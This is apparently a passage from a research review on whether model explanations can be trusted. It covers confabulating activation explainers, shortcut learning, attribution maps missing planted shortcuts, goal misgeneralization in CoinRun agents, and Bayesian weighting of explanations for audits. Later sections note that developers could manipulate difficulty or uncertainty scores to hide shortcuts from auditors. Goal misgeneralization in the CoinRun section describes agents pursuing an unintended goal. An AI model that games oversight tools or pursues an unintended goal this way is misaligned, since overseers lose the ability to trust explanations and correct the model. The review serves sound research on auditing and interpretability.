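Getting the theme wrong harms the reconstruction far more than getting the king wrong. A description that names the wrong king even works better than the vague one, because the reconstructor can infer from any king's name that the passage names a king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. They advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions, which were more often true.

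Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of truth. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* used a small Qwen model to train one tool on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately false ones. The first tool explained .70 of the variance and the second explained .68, although 99.3% of the second tool's claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. The share of the ordinary tool's claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward-based training.

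Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four tools that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the tools' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When they trained their own versions, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate in the Claude models. For a sentence about a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, one tool's explanation correctly identified the topic as a real name but gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Because claims were checked against the text, an accurate report of something the model inferred but the text didn't support would count as an error.

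Training can remove some of the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal why a model had answered wrongly. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the correct option every time except on the last question, where it indicated a wrong one. A judge read the description and decided whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the tool helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the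 model would have done without the mark, which a faithful explanation of the error would need.

These studies group false claims by how specific they are, how often they recur and how long the tool has trained. Grouping them by how familiar the text was to the model would be more relevant to the effect of training history. Researchers could compare explanations of passages that share a theme but occur either once or hundreds of times in an open model's training data. The verbalizer would complicate this comparison because it starts as a copy of that model and may have memorized the same passages. It could then name a famous text correctly even if the activation contained only the theme. Its claims about familiar texts would be true more often, but they would not reflect the activation more faithfully.

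## Shortcuts: examples learned easily for the wrong reason

Suppose the first of the invented reviews had ended with a rating: "A wonderful film, beautifully acted. 9/10." The network would still have learned the review in the first epoch, and the review would sit in the same corner of the data map. But the network might have learned to use the rating and ignore the praise. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which BERT, after training on film reviews, largely ignored the text of any review that contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

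The praise is a core feature, which predicts the label both in training and in use. A rating is a spurious feature if it predicts the label in training but not in use, for instance because the new texts quote other people's ratings to disagree with them. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a network relies on.

### When a spurious feature does harm

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a spurious feature harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They tested this on pairs of pictures stacked like the halves of a domino. The bottom picture was the core feature, and the top one was a spurious feature that always matched the label in training. For example, the network had to tell coats from dresses in the bottom half, while the top half showed a handwritten 0 for one and a 1 for the other. After training, they blanked out the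 top half to see what the network could do without it.

They measured ease by average prediction depth, the layer at which the network's answer settles. A lower depth means an easier picture. The table gives accuracies averaged over four runs, with the depth of each kind of picture in brackets.

| Core picture | Cue | Is the cue easier? | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
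| Coat or dress (3.9) | Digit (2.2) | yes | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Plane or car (6.8) | no | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Digit (2.2) | yes | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Plane or car (6.8) | no | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digit (2.2) | Plane or car (6.8) | no | 99.74% | 99.50% |
| Digit (2.2) | Character with a white patch (1.1) | yes | 99.97% | 68.78% |

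The networks with a digit as the cue performed at about chance (50%) when given only the clothes or the characters. The networks with a photograph as the cue were almost as accurate without it. The last row is less clear, because its accuracy without the cue had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs.

With the cue in place, accuracy was about 99% or higher in every row. A data map of the coats and dresses would therefore probably show mostly easy examples in the first two rows, even though only one of the two networks had learned about clothes. The first network's answers might settle a layer or two earlier, but only someone who knew how early a network normally recognizes a coat would find that odd.

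Which feature is easier to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task of sorting digits into even and odd, where every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. A network that is sensitive to position can learn where the patch is and ignore the digit. The patch does no harm to a network that cuts the picture into pieces and combines them without regard to position, because that network can't tell the two corners apart.

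### Suspiciously early answers

If a task is known to be difficult, easy examples may be a sign that the network has learned a shortcut. Murali and colleagues propose looking for a peak in the number of examples whose answers settle in the early layers. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with positive images from one source and negative images from another. Many of its answers settled within the first four layers, which is suspicious because doctors find the diagnosis difficult. Grad-CAM maps for the fourth layer highlighted areas outside the lungs, so the network was probably recognizing the source of the image.

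A third network learned to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from images in a single collection. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to find the tube instead. The answers peaked at layers 4 and 40 as well as near the end, and these early peaks were already there after one epoch. The network distinguished sick patients from the same set of healthy ones with a score of .94 when the sick patients had drains and .74 when they did not, where .5 is chance. Other differences between treated and untreated patients could explain some of this gap, but it is stronger evidence that the network relied on the drains than the Grad-CAM maps are, because it doesn't depend on an explanation method.

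The warning is of little use for easy tasks. A sentiment classifier should reach its answer early when a text contains "wonderful", so an early answer there is no reason for suspicion. A peak also describes a group of pictures, some of which may have been easy for a good reason.

*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) takes a related approach, drawing separate data maps for different types of image. Chest X-rays from two scanners separated clearly on these maps, which suggests that the network used traces the scanners left in the images. However, one of the groups contained only three images. An auditor would also have to suspect the scanner before thinking to sort the images by it.

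### Which feature the network learns first

Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on backgrounds of land or water. Bird and background usually match. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that the background dominates early learning if

(strength of the background) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the bird)

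where α is the share of pictures in which the two match. In the Waterbirds training set, 4,555 of 4,795 pictures match, so α is .95 and 2α − 1 is .90. The background then has to be only about 1.1 times as strong a signal as the bird.

Under this condition, the network's expected loss during an initial period is below log 2 for every matching picture and above log 2 for every other picture. Random guessing between two classes gives a loss of exactly log 2. Whether a picture starts out easy or hard therefore depends on its background, regardless of what the bird looks like. In real networks, difficulty scores changed considerably when the researchers removed the backgrounds, and a common-looking bird could score as harder than an unusual one because of its background.

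The order is not always so clear. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) replaced pictures with strings of numbers, each 1 or −1, to set the difficulty of the core and spurious features exactly. In one version, each feature was the product of several of these numbers. Products of many numbers are very hard to learn, because knowing all but one of the numbers doesn't help predict the product. The network learned the shorter, spurious product first and the longer, core product much later.

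In the other version, each feature was a staircase function, whose value depends on whether the sum of x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on is negative. Learning each term helps the network learn the next. The network learned the core and spurious features at the same time, which Qiu and colleagues consider closer to how networks learn from real data.

This matters for methods that look for shortcuts early in the training record. Just Train Twice, for example, takes the examples that a partly trained network gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The assumption is that these examples contradict the shortcut. This held for the products, but for the staircase functions and a harder set of dominoes, the overlap between the examples such methods flagged and those that contradicted the shortcut never reached .5, where 1 is a perfect match.

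Qiu and colleagues also show why a shortcut slows down the learning of the core feature. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a share λ of the examples, and the network has learned to use it as well as possible. It then gives the correct label a probability of λ when the feature matches and 1 − λ when it doesn't, which leaves errors of 1 − λ and λ. The remaining signal for learning the core feature, compared with a dataset without the shortcut, is

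[λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ] / ½ = 4λ(1 − λ)

This is .36 when λ is .9 and .04 when λ is .99. The network in their experiments eventually learned the core feature even when λ was .99, but also kept the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a worse outcome for a different simplified task, in which the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one.

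An example that follows the shortcut may look easy from the first epoch, even though the reason for the network's answer changes later. The network assigns a high probability to the example's label both before and after it learns the core feature. Once it has learned that feature, the shortcut and the core feature may each be enough to produce the answer, and this redundancy can make attribution methods give different results.

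A shortcut can also be learned late. In another experiment on Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked two shortcuts. The network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. A measure based on early learning missed the slower one. The network's earliest predictions were all "landbird" because most of the birds were landbirds.

### The examples that contradict the shortcut

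In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looked for shortcuts in the finished network instead of early in its training. Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds, then blurred every training picture and checked whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 71% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar interprets this as evidence that the network used a shared rule about backgrounds to classify pictures where the background matched the bird, and memorized the others one by one, which made its predictions for them fragile.

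Another interpretation is possible. The blur removed fine detail but left colours and coarse shapes, so it probably damaged the bird more than the background. A network with a general rule about birds and a weaker one about backgrounds might also change its answer once it could no longer recognize the bird. Measuring memorization scores for the same pictures would help decide between the two interpretations.

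On either reading, the most stable predictions were the ones that the shortcut supported, so an auditor who took stability as a sign of a sound rule would have trusted the wrong pictures. Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were real mismatches, but when Kumar retrained the network, balancing the flagged and unflagged pictures, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The experiment used one dataset and one training run.

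An easy record doesn't show whether the network used a sound rule or a shortcut, because both produce high and steady probabilities for the recorded label. Difficult records may be more informative, since some examples are difficult only because they contradict what the network has learned from the rest.

### Attribution maps and shortcuts that nobody suspects

An explanation might identify a shortcut when the record can't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks with known shortcuts. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. The researchers added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to all training images of one class.

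To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on a shortcut if at least about 85% of these images moved to the artefact's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every class and each of the three artefacts.

They then made attribution maps of tagged images and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. A high value is good for a network that relies on the tag but a false alarm for a normal network, because the map marks something the network doesn't use.

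| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .65 | .56 | .71 | .76 |
| SmoothGrad | .66 | .53 | .76 | .73 |
| Integrated gradients | .67 | .46 | .79 | .77 |
| Guided backpropagation | .81 | .61 | .88 | .81 |

The maps marked the tag when it mattered, but often also when it didn't. For the dogs, the normal network's gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely than the shortcut network's did. Blank areas shared by both maps may account for some of the resemblance. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

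Detecting the shortcut is harder when an auditor doesn't know about the tag and happens to examine images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues took untagged images and compared the maps from a network with the shortcut to those from a normal network. If the maps were similar, nothing in them would alert the auditor. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was .75 with guided backpropagation but only .35 to .39 with the other three methods, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that the methods fail when the shortcut is unknown. However, an auditor usually has just one network and can't see that its maps differ from those of a better one.

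The more direct evidence comes from a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. A third saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

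| Display | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Network with shortcut, not told | Network with shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned rated the faulty network 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without them. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Those who saw training images also rated the normal network 3, so the shortcut explains little of their caution. Only people who knew about the shortcut and could test for it with TCAV rejected the network.

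### A cue that is missing from the picture

An attribution map can also miss a shortcut because the cue is not in the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without a red square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The network made the error because the square was missing, and a map of that picture cannot mark something that isn't in it.

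Their remedy is to find the training pictures that most influenced the answer, then compute which pixels of those pictures the influence depends on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture showed a sheep with a red square, and the resulting pixel map marked the square. This resembles how Zheng and Jiang divided a memorization score among words, but it traces a prediction for a new input back to the training data.

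They also tested such maps on CIFAR-10 by giving the network one more training step on a partly masked picture. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the loss on the test picture by .078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by .083. A person still has to notice that the square has nothing to do with sheep, and in the sheep experiment the researchers already knew the square was there.

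### Planted words

Planted words allow a more exact test than artefacts in images, because a word is either at the top of a ranking or not. Bastings and colleagues added three kinds of shortcut to film reviews and to comments labelled as toxic or not. In the first and simplest, a single nonsense word determined the label. In the second, the nonsense word counted only if another special word was also present. In the third, the order of two nonsense words determined the label. In a summary of the same work, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". Its label is negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the review would keep its original positive label.

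The researchers checked in two ways that the networks used these words. Networks trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels followed it. Networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

For short film reviews, the table shows precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the top. The LSTM is a recurrent network. "Gradient length" scores a word by the overall size of its gradient, ignoring sign. Integrated gradients used a placeholder word as its baseline here.

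| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .95 | .50 | .51 |
| Gradient times input | .29 | .58 | .31 | 1.00 | .76 | .92 |
| Integrated gradients | .71 | .58 | .71 | 1.00 | .87 | .71 |
| LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | 1.00 | .84 | .85 |

The simplest method was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one word of a pair. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single words on the LSTM but .29 on BERT. Small technical choices also mattered. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length, precision for a single word fell from .99 to about .4.

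Integrated gradients with a row of zeros as its baseline had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. An auditor who compared the two methods would probably find that they agreed, even though both would miss the planted word in most of the short reviews.

These shortcuts were about as easy to learn as a feature can be, and the networks applied them almost without error. But precision on BERT ranged from .10 to 1.00, depending on the method and its settings, so ease of learning did not by itself make the explanation reliable. However, the study used one training run per network and did not compare examples the same network learned at different speeds.

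### Following explanations through training

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* combines a training record with attribution by scoring the words of the same 500 texts after every epoch. It defines drift as one minus the rank correlation between a text's word scores in two successive epochs, averaged over the texts. If D₂ is the drift from epoch 1 to epoch 2, and so on, the stabilization point is the first epoch t for which

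(D_t + D_{t+1}) / 2 ≤ median of all the drift values

The study fine-tuned two small language models on two tasks for five epochs, with and without a planted shortcut and with three random seeds each. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, which the paper presents as evidence that explanations settle early.

But the definition gives epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily over five epochs. Five epochs give four drift values, and their median is the average of the middle two, D₃ and D₄. The rule tests this same average at epoch 3, so epoch 3 always passes. Epoch 2 always fails because D₂ is larger than D₄. Two invented runs show that this result has little to do with stability.

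| Run | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Median | Average tested at epoch 2 | Average tested at epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores settle | .40 | .20 | .10 | .05 | .15 | .30 | .15 |
| Scores keep changing | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .825 | .875 | .825 |

Both runs have a stabilization point of 3, although the word rankings in the second are still changing almost completely from one epoch to the next. A fixed threshold or a much longer run would make the measure informative. The drift curves, which dropped early and then stayed low, are better evidence that the scores settled.

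To create a shortcut, the study put a special token that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training texts and left the validation texts unchanged. The token's share of the total attribution peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. The paper concludes that the explanations showed the model's reliance on the token when accuracy did not. Peak accuracy did fall 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points below its level without the shortcut, but a developer would notice this only by comparing against a run without it.

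The scores came from gradient times input, the method that found only 29% of the single planted words when applied to BERT on short film reviews. One of the two models was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, so the measured share may not accurately reflect how much DistilBERT relied on the token. Researchers also need to know which token to watch to compute the share, but not to compute drift. Since the study calculates drift for each text before averaging, researchers could compare the drift of easy and ambiguous examples in the same run.

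### When the cue and the goal always coincide

In all these experiments, someone could check what the network had learned by removing or moving the cue. But the training data may contain no example in which the cue and the core feature differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents, which are networks that choose actions and learn from rewards. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

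When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is misgeneralization, competent behaviour that follows a rule other than the intended one. At least three rules fit everything the agent had done in training, and telling them apart requires testing it in new situations.

| Situation | "Get the coin" | "Reach the wall" | "Keep moving right" | What the agent did |
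|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the end wall, as in training | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end | went to the end |
| Coin in another place | goes to the coin | goes to the end | goes to the end | usually went to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | goes to the coin | stops at the wall | goes through | went through, 114 times out of 114 |

All three rules earn the same reward in every training level, so how quickly the agent mastered each level doesn't show which rule it learned.

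Attribution did not reveal the agent's goal either. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This matched the critic's estimates, which were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. But the actor went straight through the wall, so a reader who used the critic's map to explain the agent's behaviour would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall. "Keep moving right" is also hard to show on a map, because a direction is not an object that the map can highlight.

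A map has a similar problem when two features occupy the same pixels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. A map that highlighted the yellow line during training could have been perfectly accurate without showing whether the agent was using colour or shape.

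Adding a few training examples in which the shortcut and the real goal lead to different behavior can make a large difference. When only 2% of the CoinRun levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went after the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and that agent found coins anywhere. The maze agents, whose goal was cheese, needed more variety. They kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it could appear across quite a large area. The rare levels with a displaced coin are also the only ones whose training record could reveal the shortcut, as with the waterbirds on land.

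*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the way an agent was trained predicts its behaviour in new situations. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. This is close to this report's question, but the paper looks at a sequence of training stages rather than the record of a single example.

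Another approach is to use an agent that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree to choose the actions, so no post-hoc explanation is necessary. In its case study, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid and a patch of lava never moved. The tree shows the agent's rule, including any reliance on these fixed positions. The study still tested for misgeneralization on levels with random goals and moving lava. Another tree then solved these levels and remained readable. This approach doesn't help an auditor who has to judge an existing neural network.

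Developers can also let the training procedure search for situations that separate the shortcut from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a procedure that favours levels with high regret, the difference between the most reward an agent could have collected and what it did collect. A level in which the agent runs past the coin has high regret, so the procedure selects more levels like it. This requires a reward that is also correct in the new levels, which is much easier to provide for a coin in a video game than for a diagnosis.

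## Should oversight weight explanations by how the input was learned?

Suppose an auditor estimates from earlier tests that a film-review classifier based about 20% of its verdicts on ratings such as "9/10" and ignored the text. An explanation of one verdict then highlights the rating. How much this should raise the auditor's suspicion that the rating decided this verdict depends on how often the explanation method highlights ratings the classifier used and how often it highlights ratings the classifier ignored. If those rates vary with how the classifier learned the input, the same highlight deserves more weight on some inputs than on others.

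### What a highlighted shortcut is worth

Call the highlight a flag. The hit rate is the share of verdicts with a flag among those where the network used the rating, and the false-alarm rate is the share with a flag among those where it did not. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the auditor's earlier estimate, which it expresses as odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × hit rate / false-alarm rate

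odds without a flag = odds before × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The fraction in each line is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result should change the estimate. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change it. A probability of 20% equals odds of .2/.8, or .25. With a hit rate of .8 and a false-alarm rate of .1, a flag multiplies those odds by 8, giving odds of 2, or a probability of 2/3. The table shows this calculation for three groups of inputs with invented rates.

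| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | .8 | .1 | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Easy | .5 | .25 | 2 | 33% | 14% |
| Memorized | .3 | .3 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

No published study reports the real rates. Experiments with planted shortcuts come closest, but they report results for whole datasets rather than for groups with different training histories. The table gives ambiguous inputs the best rates because attribution methods agreed most on them in the one study that compared the groups. Higher agreement may not mean higher accuracy, so the true order could differ.

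The last column matters most in a routine audit, where most displays show nothing suspicious. A clean display on an ambiguous input nearly rules out the shortcut, but on an easy input it lowers the shortcut's probability only from 20% to 14%.

The starting estimate may also differ between groups. Inputs that follow a shortcut tend to look easy, so the rating might determine 40% of the verdicts on easy inputs. A flag would raise the probability that the rating determined a given verdict to 57%, and a clean display would lower it only to 31%. In that case, an auditor should be more suspicious of an easy input with a clean display than of an average input with no explanation.

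### When several explanations count as one

An auditor might run two methods on an ambiguous input and get a flag from both. If their errors were independent, the auditor could multiply the odds by 8 twice, which would raise the probability from 20% to 94%. If the second method always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 67%, where it was after the first flag. So if methods agree more on ambiguous inputs because they share a calculation, a second method could be less useful there.

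The same problem affects audits of many inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on ratings at all, again starts with an estimate of 20%, and sees clean displays for ten easy reviews. Treating the ten as independent would reduce the estimate to about 0.4%. But a method that misses the rating in one easy review may miss it in all of them for the same reason, in which case ten clean displays provide little more evidence than one.

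### What the auditor would gain

Suppose the classifier handles 1,000 reviews, of which 700 are easy, 200 ambiguous and 100 memorized. At the rates in the table, the rating determined 200 of the verdicts, and the method flags 288 reviews, 108 of them correctly. An auditor with time to examine only 48 flagged reviews would expect to find 18 real shortcuts by picking at random. Examining the 48 flagged reviews in the ambiguous group instead would turn up 32.

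Weighting would also protect against a change in the mix of inputs. An auditor who ignores the groups has to use the average rates, which put every flagged review at 37.5%. That figure is right on average for this collection, but too high for one with more easy reviews and too low for one with more ambiguous reviews. Separate rates for each group would still apply if they stayed the same. They may not, since the chest X-ray study found that the link between a map's appearance and the model's errors changed direction between hospitals.

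An auditor who examines only ambiguous reviews, where flags are most likely to be right, would miss 140 of the 200 verdicts that the rating decided, because those 140 are in the easy group. It would be safer to keep some time for easy reviews, including some with clean displays.

### Objections to weighting

Difficulty scores change when developers retrain a network, and sorting inputs into the wrong group reduces the benefit. If one in five inputs in each group belonged in the other, a flag would raise the probability to 59% in the ambiguous group and 39% in the easy one, and the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 20.

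New inputs have no training record, so an overseer would have to sort them by a stand-in such as disagreement between saved checkpoints. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis, Rabanser (2025) shows that checkpoints can be used to detect wrong answers without training several networks, but nobody has shown that they can be used to detect poor explanations. The memorized row of the table would not apply to new inputs.

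Outside auditors may have access only to the finished model, in which case they would have to trust any difficulty scores the developer supplied. People who contribute training data can manipulate memorization scores. With the weights in the table, a developer that wanted to hide a shortcut would also have a motive to manipulate the scores, because auditors would ignore flags on inputs that looked memorized.

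Rabanser describes a similar abuse of uncertainty. A company can train a model to report low confidence on chosen inputs while its overall accuracy stays high, and use this to deny people a service. For example, a lender could make its model return no decision for applicants from one district. The proposed defence combines a test of calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Developers might be able to prove facts about a training record in a similar way, but they would also have to prove that the record belonged to the model in use.

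### People in rare groups

Weighting could also be unfair to people with unusual cases. Networks tend to learn rare kinds of examples late or by memorizing them, so a rule that discounts explanations for such inputs could mostly affect minorities.

Explanation quality can differ between groups of people. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but wrongly highlight fever and heart rate for female patients, doctors will distrust the model's errors about men and accept its errors about women.

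They looked for such differences between men and women in data on German credit applicants and on students, and between racial groups in data on American defendants. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset and explained the predictions with six attribution methods. One of their tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity, added slight noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranked highest. If the prediction changed a lot, the explanation had left out something important.

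Of 162 comparisons across all measures, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. On the noise test, 11 of 36 comparisons were significant, and 7 of those involved the neural network. The groups differed significantly in a third of the comparisons for integrated gradients, but in only one of 27 for MAPLE, a method that fits a simple model around each input.

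These tests show that explanation quality differed, but not that the minority always got the worse explanations. Some of the differences are also not faults. Of the 162 comparisons, 36 counted how many features an explanation used, and Dai and colleagues point out that a model may really use more features for one group than for another.

Weighting adds a risk on top of any such difference. Suppose 10% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants fall into a group where flags have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the auditor investigates only when the probability of a shortcut exceeds 25%. An explanation could then never trigger an investigation for four in ten minority applicants. The auditor would be right to ignore those flags, but should then test the decisions another way, such as by changing the suspected feature and running the model again.

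### Agreement between models as a direct predictor

Training history is an indirect guide to the quality of an explanation, and more direct ones exist. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes the Explanation Reliability Score, which compares the explanations of one input across several models that make the same prediction:

R = average rank correlation between the models' attribution scores, over all pairs of models

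The paper illustrates the score with a defendant whom five models all classify as high risk. The explanation for one model, made of many decision trees, attributes the forecast mainly to prior convictions, while the explanation for a logistic regression attributes it mainly to age. The correlation between explanations, averaged over the ten pairs of models (R), is .38. The paper recommends reporting an explanation when R is above .7, treating it as tentative when R is between .5 and .7, and sending the case to a person when R is below .5.

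The study tested the score, R, by computing it from four models and checking whether a fifth model's explanation agreed. The fifth model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above .7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below .5. The odds of agreement were about 16 times as high for the high scores as for the low ones (8.3 against 0.52). However, the study chose and tested the thresholds on the same datasets. All the data were tables with two possible outcomes, and four of the five models were built from decision trees, so the fifth model was usually similar to most of the others.

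The score measures agreement between models, so, like a stability test, it can penalize faithful explanations of models that rely on different evidence. If all five classifiers relied on the rating, R could be high and the explanations correct, but the auditor would still have to notice that the rating is a shortcut.

The score may also favour different inputs than agreement between methods does. Methods agreed most on ambiguous texts, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests that models disagree most about inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could reverse the prediction, although it doesn't report a separate test of this. Both could be true, because the first comparison applies different methods to the same model, while the second applies the same method to different models. An auditor who used "agreement" for both might give the same input a high weight and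 a low one.

### Learning to reject poor explanations

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a second model to decide when an explanation is too poor to show. Their system, REX, receives the attribution scores for a prediction, along with measures of their faithfulness and stability. It learns from explanations that people labelled good or poor. If it classifies an explanation as poor, it withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

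They tested REX on five datasets with simulated human judgements. A good explanation had to be faithful, stable and plausible. The table covers three of the datasets and a later study with real people. It gives the chance that a method scored a good explanation above a poor one, where .5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Breast cancer surgery | Asleep or awake | Income | Real people, football shots |
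|---|---|---|---|---|
| REX | .67 | .77 | .94 | .64 |
| Model's confidence | .62 | .24 | .58 | .46 |
| Similarity to the training data | .61 | .54 | .63 | .39 |

REX scored .90 and .99 on the other two datasets, in part because of the study's design. The researchers labelled the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations as poor, and they also gave REX the faithfulness and stability measurements as inputs, so it could partly infer the labels.

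The study with real people doesn't have this problem. Its 175 participants judged explanations of a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to score, and five people rated each of the 1,050 explanations. REX still did better than the alternatives, but .64 is a modest result. The ratings also measured whether people agreed with an explanation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

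On the sleep data, the model's more confident predictions usually had worse explanations (a score of .24), while on the other two simulated datasets in the table they had slightly better ones. If a difficulty score based on training history mainly reflects confidence, its relationship to explanation quality could also change direction between datasets, and an overseer would have to measure it for each task.

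### Would training history add anything?

Stradiotti and colleagues gave REX no information about training, and the Explanation Reliability Score uses none either. Researchers could add a difficulty score to either method and test whether it then predicts explanation quality better on new inputs. The difficulty score would be worth adding only if explanation quality varied with difficulty among inputs that the method already rated the same. For example, if explanations with R above .7 were right about equally often for easy and ambiguous inputs, knowing which kind an input was would not help.

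An input's learning history is more likely to be useful where the direct measures are unavailable. The Explanation Reliability Score needs several models that make the same prediction, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* acknowledges that a developer with only one model cannot use it to screen explanations as they are produced. Neural networks would benefit most from such screening. Among pairs of small neural networks that made the same prediction, 34.4% had explanations whose rank correlation was below .5, compared with 10.0% of pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% of pairs of linear models.

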